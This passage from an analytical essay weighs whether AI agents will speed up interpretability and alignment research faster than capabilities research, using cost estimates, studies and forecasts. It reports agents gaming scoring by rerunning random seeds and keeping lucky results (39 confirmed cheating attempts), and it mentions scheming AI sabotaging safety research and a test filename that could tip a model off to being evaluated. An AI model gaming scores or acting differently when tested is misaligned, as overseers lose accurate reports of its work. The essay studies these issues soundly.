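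The second column assumes, as before, that a model as large as the hypothetical one reads 2,000 tokens per feature, and it counts only the cost of the chips. The agent's prices are what a customer pays, so the gap in compute is smaller than the gap in dollars. Even so, having agents explain a ten-million-entry dictionary would cost 140 to 600 times as much as training it, which costs $28,000.

With ten times as many agents, a project would run out of inference compute long before it ran out of experiment compute. But few projects need an agent to examine every feature. A team could label all the features in the simple way and send agents only to the 1% that seem relevant to a safety question. Doing this for a dictionary of ten million entries would cost between $39,000 and $170,000. Delphi did as well on these 27 features for less money, which suggests the team should first find a better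 way to score descriptions.

### Projects that train models

Automated alignment research often does involve training. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave Claude agents a problem meant to resemble humans supervising AI systems cleverer than they are. A weak model labels some training data, with mistakes, and the agents must use those labels to train a stronger model. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

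PGR = (score achieved − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion, so each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days, using a combined 800 hours.

Wen and colleagues put the total cost at roughly $18,000 "in compute and API calls", or about $22 per agent-hour. Anthropic's announcement says this covers tokens and model training, so it includes both inference and experiments, but neither source gives the split. If inference cost $4 per agent-hour, as in Anthropic's later study, the other $18 would pay for nine chips per agent. If each agent used only one chip, inference would have cost about $20 per agent-hour. We therefore can't tell from the total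 whether compute for experiments or for inference would run out first. The whole project cost about as much as 75 small pretraining tests.

The gains were harder to confirm on a production model. Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and the improvement was half a point, within the noise. They had tried only one simple way of asking the model for its judgement, and suspect that it drew out too little information. They also found that some approaches fail on small models but might work on more capable ones, so a search using only small models could miss them.

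More agents don't necessarily bring more ideas, either. When Wen and colleagues gave all nine agents the same open instruction, most settled on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own answers. Giving each agent a different direction kept the ideas varied and produced better results.

The later study, by Chen and colleagues, comes closer to a full audit. Five agents worked on each alignment failure for up to 48 hours, running half-hour trials on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using a single H200 chip. Inference cost about $4 per agent-hour, so running all five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960. Training for about 150 trials would take 75 chip-hours, or $150 at $2 per chip-hour. Scoring the trained models took additional compute, but even if that cost as much as the training, the agents' inference would cost about three times as much as all the experiments.

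Validation also took fairly little compute here. The team tested the winning methods on benchmarks the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Most of the gains persisted.

Chen and colleagues also used agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 to work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the agents tried more than 50 sets of training data. The model trained on the best set had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. That set contained only about 2,400 examples. If each example had 1,000 tokens, one training pass on the hypothetical model would take 1.4×10^18 FLOP. That is less than the probe experiment takes, although the model would fill about 20 chips during training. So an alignment experiment can use as little compute as an interpretability experiment that leaves the weights unchanged,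 even if it trains every weight of a frontier model.

This depends on failures showing up quickly. Chen and colleagues warn that some may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to see them reliably. In that case, alignment research could progress more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

Some automated capabilities research also needs little compute. In the software project autoresearch (Karpathy, 2026), an AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU, and keeps the change if the model predicts new text better. The agent repeats this process all night. It can complete at most 96 runs in eight hours, which cost $16 in chip time. At $4 an hour, the agent would cost $32, again more than the experiments. Each run is a quarter as long as a run on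 the SAE benchmark.

Applied to all these projects, the audit gives the following picture:

| Project | One trial | Likely to run out first with ten times the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Improving SAEs | 20 minutes on one GPU | Validation |
| Explaining SAE features | 24 short prompts per description | Inference |
| Weak-to-strong training | Under two hours of fine-tuning | Unclear, since the costs are not split |
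| Fixing alignment failures | 30 minutes on one H200 | Inference |
| autoresearch | Five minutes on one GPU | Validation on larger models |

No entry in either field lists experiment compute as the clear limit. But people begin by automating problems that have short runs and automatic scores, so the sample leaves out research that needs long runs and can't show that the two fields need equal amounts of experiment compute. The projects also can't confirm the assumed compute share of 0.1 for interpretability. They do show, through autoresearch and the AI submissions to the contest that produced Muon, that automated capabilities research doesn't have to wait for large training runs.

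### The compute that runs the researchers

Inference is also a growing cost for researchers who work alongside agents. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in mid-August the company's median researcher used over $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used over $7,000. OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. By November, the median was $2,400 a day, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. Emberson gives an estimate of the growth rate in the title *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

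At $2 per chip-hour, $2,400 a day buys 1,200 chip-hours, enough for ten small pretraining tests or 600 probes. OpenAI's actual compute cost is probably lower, because list prices normally include a profit margin. Even if that cost is only a quarter of the list price, the chips that run one median researcher's agents could instead train 150 probes a day.

These bills change the spending check from the previous section, where a researcher cost $10,000 a week. Agents at $2,400 a day add $12,000 over a five-day week, raising labour costs to $22,000. With a compute share of 0.1, a team would get the most from its money by spending about $2,400 a week on experiments, a fifth of what it spends on inference. That rises to $18,000 with a share of 0.45, or 1.5 times its inference spending. As spending on agents rises, interpretability teams would therefore be using most of their compute to run agents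 well before capabilities teams were. OpenAI's median covers its whole research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so an interpretability team's bill could be quite different.

A shortage of chips limits AI researchers as well as their experiments, which matters for the five-step argument. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and progress follows the Cobb-Douglas formula. The best division gives experiments 10% of the chips in interpretability and 45% in capabilities research, and uses the rest to run the AI researchers. Halving the number of chips would halve the pace of both fields, even though interpretability experiments need little compute, because running the AI researchers would take the other 90% of that field's chips.

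The fields do differ if AI researchers need less compute to run. If the same chips could support ten times as many equally good researchers, interpretability would go 7.9 times faster and capabilities research 3.5 times faster, as calculated earlier. Those figures therefore apply if AI researchers become more efficient, or if a company takes chips from elsewhere to run more of them. Much of the efficiency gain would come from capabilities research, so interpretability's advantage depends partly on progress in that field.

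A company may not have many idle chips to offer. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons, and the compute allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which took up about 85% of the freed compute. OpenAI also reports a record number of experiments per active experimenter that month. It can't say how much of this is due to agents, because the supply of compute had also grown. It thinks compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

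### False gains from many attempts

Agents can try far more ideas than people can, and some bad ideas will score well by luck. A co-author of Google DeepMind's research on automating probe design raised this problem in a comment on *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*. The DeepMind project used AlphaEvolve, a system that has language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. The co-author quoted the DeepMind paper's finding that a large early drop on one of its charts came from "climbing randomness". The team had reported its main results on data not used in the search. The co-author also pointed out that the last improvement in one of Karpathy's runs was a change of random seed.

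If 150 methods are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent, the best score will be about 2.6 standard errors too high on average. Chen and colleagues' agents tried about that many methods per failure. On a benchmark with 200 yes-or-no examples and a true success rate of 50%, one standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so the best-scoring method would look about 9 points better than it is. With 1,500 methods, it would look about 12 points better. Chen and colleagues combined several benchmarks, which reduces the noise, but they acknowledge that selecting the best score biases it upwards.

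Ten times as many attempts therefore make the illusory gain only slightly larger. Small real gains are a bigger problem, because halving the size of a gain quadruples the number of runs needed to confirm it. Once agents have found the large improvements in a field, they could use most of their compute trying to tell small ones from noise.

Some agents exploited the noise on purpose. In the weak-to-strong study, where agents could submit as many answers as they liked, one agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best by chance, and used it to train the next generation. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a better score. One such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. Limiting submissions didn't help Wen and colleagues much, because the agents rationed their submissions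 and used the same tricks. Limits worked only when they were very strict, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

A fresh test removes the bias, and the compute it needs depends on what has to be run. Chen and colleagues could retrain ten finalists with three new seeds each in 15 chip-hours, a fifth of the compute for the original search. A proper test of the changes to SAEs takes more compute than the entire search did.

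Compute limits probe research much less. On the hypothetical model, an agent could fit 1,000 designs to stored activations with about 6×10^16 FLOP. Running the agent would take 2×10^18 FLOP if it were as large as the model under study and processed 10,000 tokens per design. Collecting activations from 10,000 new prompts for a fair final test would take another 2×10^18. The project would need about four chip-hours in total, and ten times as many agents would need at most 40. A team that size would probably run out of correctly labelled examples first, because each fresh test needs new ones.

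## Weighing the limits that cheap experiments leave in place

The speedups calculated earlier assume that AI systems add equally useful labour to both fields. With the assumed compute shares, ten times the labour makes capabilities research 3.5 times faster, and interpretability needs only about four times the labour to match that. So if both fields get ten times the labour, but less than about a third of the extra labour in interpretability produces usable results, interpretability speeds up less than capabilities research despite needing less compute. That fraction depends mainly on whether anyone can tell right answers from wrong ones.

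### Scoring ten research areas

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* asks which areas of AI research AI will speed up tenfold first. A forecaster who spent about a week on the question scored five safety areas and five capabilities areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means that automation helps more. Two of the areas scored as follows:

| What a high score means | Weight | Interpretability | Pretraining algorithms |
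|---|---|---|---|
| Success and failure are easy to recognise | 2.5 | 3.88 | 7.50 |
| Progress is limited by labour more than by compute | 2.5 | 7.88 | 2.12 |
| The work is routine engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.56 | 6.12 |
| Tasks are short | 1.0 | 7.62 | 3.12 |
| AI companies want to automate it | 0.5 | 3.88 | 9.38 |
| Scheming AI systems would do little damage | 0.4 | 2.00 | 9.00 |
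| AI systems have many papers and much code to learn from | 0.2 | 4.88 | 7.75 |
| Weighted average | | 5.53 | 5.37 |

(A scheming AI secretly works against the people it works for, and might sabotage safety research in particular.)

The scores are judgments. The forecaster scored each area after skimming papers and reading AI-written reports on the daily work in it. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also scored the areas, and the forecaster took a weighted average, with five-eighths of the weight on the human scores. The scores for two factors rested on slightly more evidence. The forecaster counted papers on Google Scholar to estimate the amount of material available, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate ten papers per area for how much insight they needed. The two decimal places come from the averaging and don't reflect the scores' accuracy.

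Dropping the compute factor and dividing by the remaining weights changes the order a good deal:

| Area | Overall | Without compute |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | 7.35 | 7.6 |
| Training and inference efficiency | 7.09 | 7.8 |
| Data generation | 6.22 | 7.2 |
| Post-training | 6.21 | 7.0 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | 5.2 |
| AI control (containing AI that may be misaligned) | 5.78 | 4.8 |
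| Interpretability | 5.53 | 4.6 |
| Pretraining algorithms | 5.37 | 6.7 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work too hard for people to check) | 4.76 | 3.9 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | 1.6 |

Interpretability ranks narrowly ahead of pretraining, and only because of compute. Lowering the weight on compute from 2.5 to 2.2 would reverse the order, as would raising pretraining's compute score from 2.1 to 2.7. The higher score seems reasonable, given how many pretraining improvements Patel and Han found in runs of about ten chip-hours.

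Interpretability's advantage on compute isn't enough to rank it above the other four capabilities areas. The weight on compute would have to rise from 2.5 to about 4 for interpretability to pass data generation, and to nearly 15, more than twice all the other weights together, for it to pass scaffolding. By the forecaster's scores, compute limits those four areas less than it limits pretraining, though more than it limits interpretability, and their results are easier to check than interpretability's. Alignment theory gets a perfect 10 for compute but ranks last, which shows how little a low compute requirement achieves by itself.

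Adding up scores may be the wrong way to combine them, because a strength in one factor can then make up for a weakness in another. If the weaker of the two most heavily weighted factors limits progress, interpretability scores 3.88, its score for feedback, and pretraining scores 2.12, its score for compute. Interpretability then ties with data generation and still trails post-training, efficiency and scaffolding. Leaving out scheming, which some readers thought explained the result, doesn't move interpretability above those four areas either.

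A LessWrong reader objected more convincingly that all five capabilities areas belong to the current way of building language models. None of them covers work like inventing the transformer, which took taste and creativity. The forecaster agreed that the forecast matters much less if progress comes to depend on another paradigm. In that case, capabilities research would have more of the problems interpretability has now.

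### Why a correct explanation is hard to recognise

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Capabilities research mostly targets things that are easy to measure. A team trains a model, tests it on a benchmark, changes the training and repeats. An alignment team wants to know whether a powerful model will do something harmful once people rely on it, but can't safely find out by letting people rely on it. The team has to use substitutes, such as probes or tests on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the powerful model.

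Interpretability researchers haven't agreed on which substitute measures to use. Barez and colleagues note that researchers compare sparse autoencoders by how sparse they are or how well they reconstruct activations, and compare circuit-finding methods by their speed or the faithfulness of the circuits they find. An improvement on one measure can't be compared with an improvement on another. Barez and colleagues also leave open whether an objectively correct mechanistic explanation exists.

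Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, ran into this when they tried to grade an agent. They built it on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it circuits that human researchers had already found in small models. Its job was to work out what each component did:

1. The agent looks at results from standard tools, such as activation patching and maps of which tokens an attention head reads from.
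2. It writes down three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
3. It designs new prompts to test the hypotheses, and repeats until it settles on one.
4. Claude then groups the components that seem to do the same job.

On average, the agent took 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 compared the agent's explanations with the published ones for six circuits, and they matched fairly well. But a simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and answered in one go, did about as well. Either the agent's extra experiments added little, or the grading couldn't detect what they added.

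Looking more closely, Haklay and colleagues found problems with the grading, including that the published answers weren't always right. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it reads from the token just before. But on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention only 42% of the time, so an agent that reported this accurately would lose marks.

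Another was that Claude already knew some of the answers. When asked about a well-known GPT-2 circuit that works out which of two people is receiving something, it listed the attention heads and their roles from memory. For another circuit, it guessed roughly the right algorithm without running anything. To see how much the agent relied on evidence, the team blended its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy hardly fell until the scrambled share exceeded 70%. The collapse after that shows that the agent didn't rely on memory alone, but a task is a poor test of experimental skill if the agent can lose over half its signal without much effect.

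Haklay and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no human answers, which they call a proof of concept. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good grouping puts together heads that can be swapped with little effect. For the 18 heads of the GPT-2 circuit, testing every pair on 40 prompts takes about 12,000 short forward passes, which is very little compute. In four of five tasks, groupings that scored well also tended to agree with the experts' groupings. But the measure only tests which heads belong together. It doesn't test whether the description of what they do is true.

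The remaining limit is human review. Chenhao Tan's group found that experts needed 2.2 hours to evaluate one research output. If a team's agents finish 100 projects a week, evaluating them takes 220 hours, a full week's work for five or six experts. A thousand projects would take 55 experts, even though the agents' experiments might fit on a few dozen chips.

### Interpretability tasks that do have a score

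Parts of interpretability research can be scored, and agents are improving at them. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, and a ready-made dictionary of 131,072 features for Gemma 2 9B, so the task involves no training. The agent writes its own test texts, sees which features respond, and submits the one it thinks best represents the concept.

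The best agent's features scored 92.9 out of 100 at separating texts about the concept from other texts, close to the 98.9 for features chosen by experts. Agents did much worse when the test was to strengthen the chosen feature and see whether the model began writing about the concept. On a judge's scale from 0 to 4, the best agent's features raised the relevance of the model's text by about 1.3 points, and the experts' features raised it by 2.3. The agents could design sensible comparisons but often misread the results, a problem that more forward passes wouldn't fix.

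Now that the task has a score, developers can train agents to do better on it, so this gap may close quickly. But finding a feature for a named concept is a small part of interpretability. Answers to questions like "what is this model planning?" are much harder to score, because nobody has a list of correct answers.

AI judges may take over some of the reviewing. *Mechanist* (2026) tested three AI research systems on reproducing 16 recent interpretability papers, with a human judge and an AI judge both scoring how reliable the results were. It reports that both judges ranked its own system first, Claude Code second, and a system called AI Scientist third. So an AI judge can rank research systems roughly as a person would, which saves a lot of expert time. Deciding whether one surprising new finding is true is harder, and reproducing published papers doesn't test whether an AI judge can do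 it.

Chen and colleagues report a similar limit on their success at training out alignment failures. Their results cover failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

### Agents on open-ended questions

The best test of such research so far comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 for running AI models and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who had spent months on the same questions then graded its papers.

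Both questions are close to interpretability. One was about how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is working on data unlike its training data, and the agent looked for signals inside the model.

The agent managed all the engineering. It ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken machines and wrote up the results. The graders found its first hypotheses reasonable and much like their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. In the tabular project, the agent tried a few internal signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could, which the grader called a "proof by example" fallacy.

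Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for AI models unspent, so compute wasn't what stopped the agent. In the persona project, it had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but chose one after five hours and dropped the others. When AI reviewers repeatedly told it that the drafts weren't good enough, it added caveats and narrowed its claims, but never started again with a better design. When the team repeated the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes. It had spent most of the money trying hypotheses before it began to test one at a larger scale.

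The sample is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team doubt that runaway AI progress is near, which could bias how they read the logs. They couldn't test Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. A stronger model may do much better, and the agents did improve when allowed to reason for longer.

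The result alone is also not evidence of a difference between the fields, since the same agents would presumably have failed at an open-ended capabilities question too. It matters here because capabilities research may have fewer open-ended questions to answer. A company can make a model more capable by raising one benchmark score after another, and agents are good at that. Kirgis and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much of frontier development works this way. If most of it does, agents that lack judgment will speed up capabilities research a lot, but they will speed up interpretability only in the parts that have scores.

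David Africa, who graded the persona paper, had argued much the same about alignment research some months earlier in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026). He wrote that AI was rapidly automating technical execution, and that the main difficulty was turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which were worth pursuing. He expected this to stay true for at least 18 months. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were more divided. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, while two participants said the hard part of having ideas would be telling the good ones from the bad. The interviews were about AI research in general, where compute probably matters more than in interpretability.

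### More tests can mean more of the same mistake

If experiments need little compute, a team can run many of them, but that won't remove an error they all share. Suppose a company has ten tests for deception, each of which misses a deceptive model one time in five. If the tests fail independently, all ten miss it about once in ten million times. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that all the tests share a flaw that makes them miss the model, such as a wrong idea of what deception looks like in the activations. Then the chance that all ten miss it is about 5%, and running a hundred more tests of the same kind won't reduce it.

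Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers to make this worse. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Training on human approval also removes only the errors that people notice. Some errors may be ones that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

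In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors. In capabilities research this happens quickly, because a training method that doesn't work produces a worse model. But an overconfident safety assessment may cause no visible trouble until the company has released a dangerous model.

Even correct results have to reach someone who can act on them. The position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* disputes a popular forecast that most alignment work will happen during a critical period of 6 to 12 months, when AI systems are capable enough to do it. It argues that progress depends on building institutional capacity, so a sudden supply of AI researchers would not be enough to produce the work.

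The argument seems strongest for things that take a long time to set up. A company needs people who can judge the results and managers who will delay a release because of them. It can't get either in a few months by buying more chips, and interpretability's low compute needs don't help. But institutions can also hold back capabilities research, and an obstacle shared by both fields wouldn't change which speeds up first. Companies already have a strong incentive to remove the obstacles to capabilities research, though, and less incentive to do the same for interpretability. In the ten-area scoring, interpretability gets 3.88 for companies' incentive to automate it, while every capabilities area gets at least 8.75.

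### Will feedback on capabilities get worse?

A commenter on the ten-area forecast replied that capabilities research won't keep its good feedback. Nearly all such research aims at more capability for the same cost, so researchers have to measure capability. Once AI systems do well on most tasks that take a week, the obvious test is to give them harder tasks that take even longer, and researchers would then wait a long time to learn whether each experiment worked. They would have to speed up the tests or find a quicker substitute for them.

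Safety research might be less affected. The most direct test of whether an AI is aligned would be to let it gain enough power to take over and see if it does. Nobody would run that test, so safety researchers already rely on substitute tests, many of which are short. The commenter expects AI systems to go through a period of excelling at tasks that take hours but failing at tasks that take months. Many kinds of alignment research could still make progress during that period.

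There is good evidence that testing is getting more expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that researchers could cut the compute for an older benchmark of fixed questions by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the best method cuts it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. Running nine models once on nine agent benchmarks cost about $40,000 for one leaderboard, and running each test eight times would cost $320,000. Repeats matter because an agent that succeeded in 60% of single runs on one benchmark succeeded in all eight runs only 25% of the time.

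Shorter versions of these tests with smaller budgets may also miss real improvements. In a note on measuring model ability, METR (2026) gives reasons to think that new models differ from old ones mostly when they have a large budget for a task.

The commenter grants two important exceptions. Researchers who make training or inference more efficient hold the model's ability constant, so they don't need long tests of that ability. Pretraining researchers can measure perplexity in minutes on any text the model hasn't seen, but researchers working on scaffolding, post-training and data generation have no equivalent metric.

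If those three areas lost their whole advantage in feedback, their feedback scores would fall to interpretability's 3.88. Post-training's overall score would drop from 6.21 to 5.19, below interpretability's 5.53. Data generation would drop to 5.60 and scaffolding to 6.30, both still ahead of interpretability. Efficiency would stay at 7.09 and pretraining at 5.37. Even on this assumption, which is very generous to the reply, interpretability would move up only one place among the six areas, from fifth to fourth.

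The claim that safety tests will stay short is also only partly right. A probe or a patching experiment on a short prompt gives its result in minutes, however capable the model is. But if a failure appears only after an agent has worked for days, researchers need a long run to see it and the long transcript to explain it. A short test is also useful only if it measures the right thing. Perplexity has a long record of falling as models become more capable, but no interpretability measure has a comparable record of predicting whether a model is safe.

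*Can we safely automate alignment research* makes the related point that problems with evaluating AI work can arise in many fields besides alignment. These problems could slow capabilities research in the long run. But the slowdown the commenter describes begins only once AI systems are good at week-long tasks, and by then agents will have been using the quick feedback they have now to improve scaffolds, training data and efficiency for some time.
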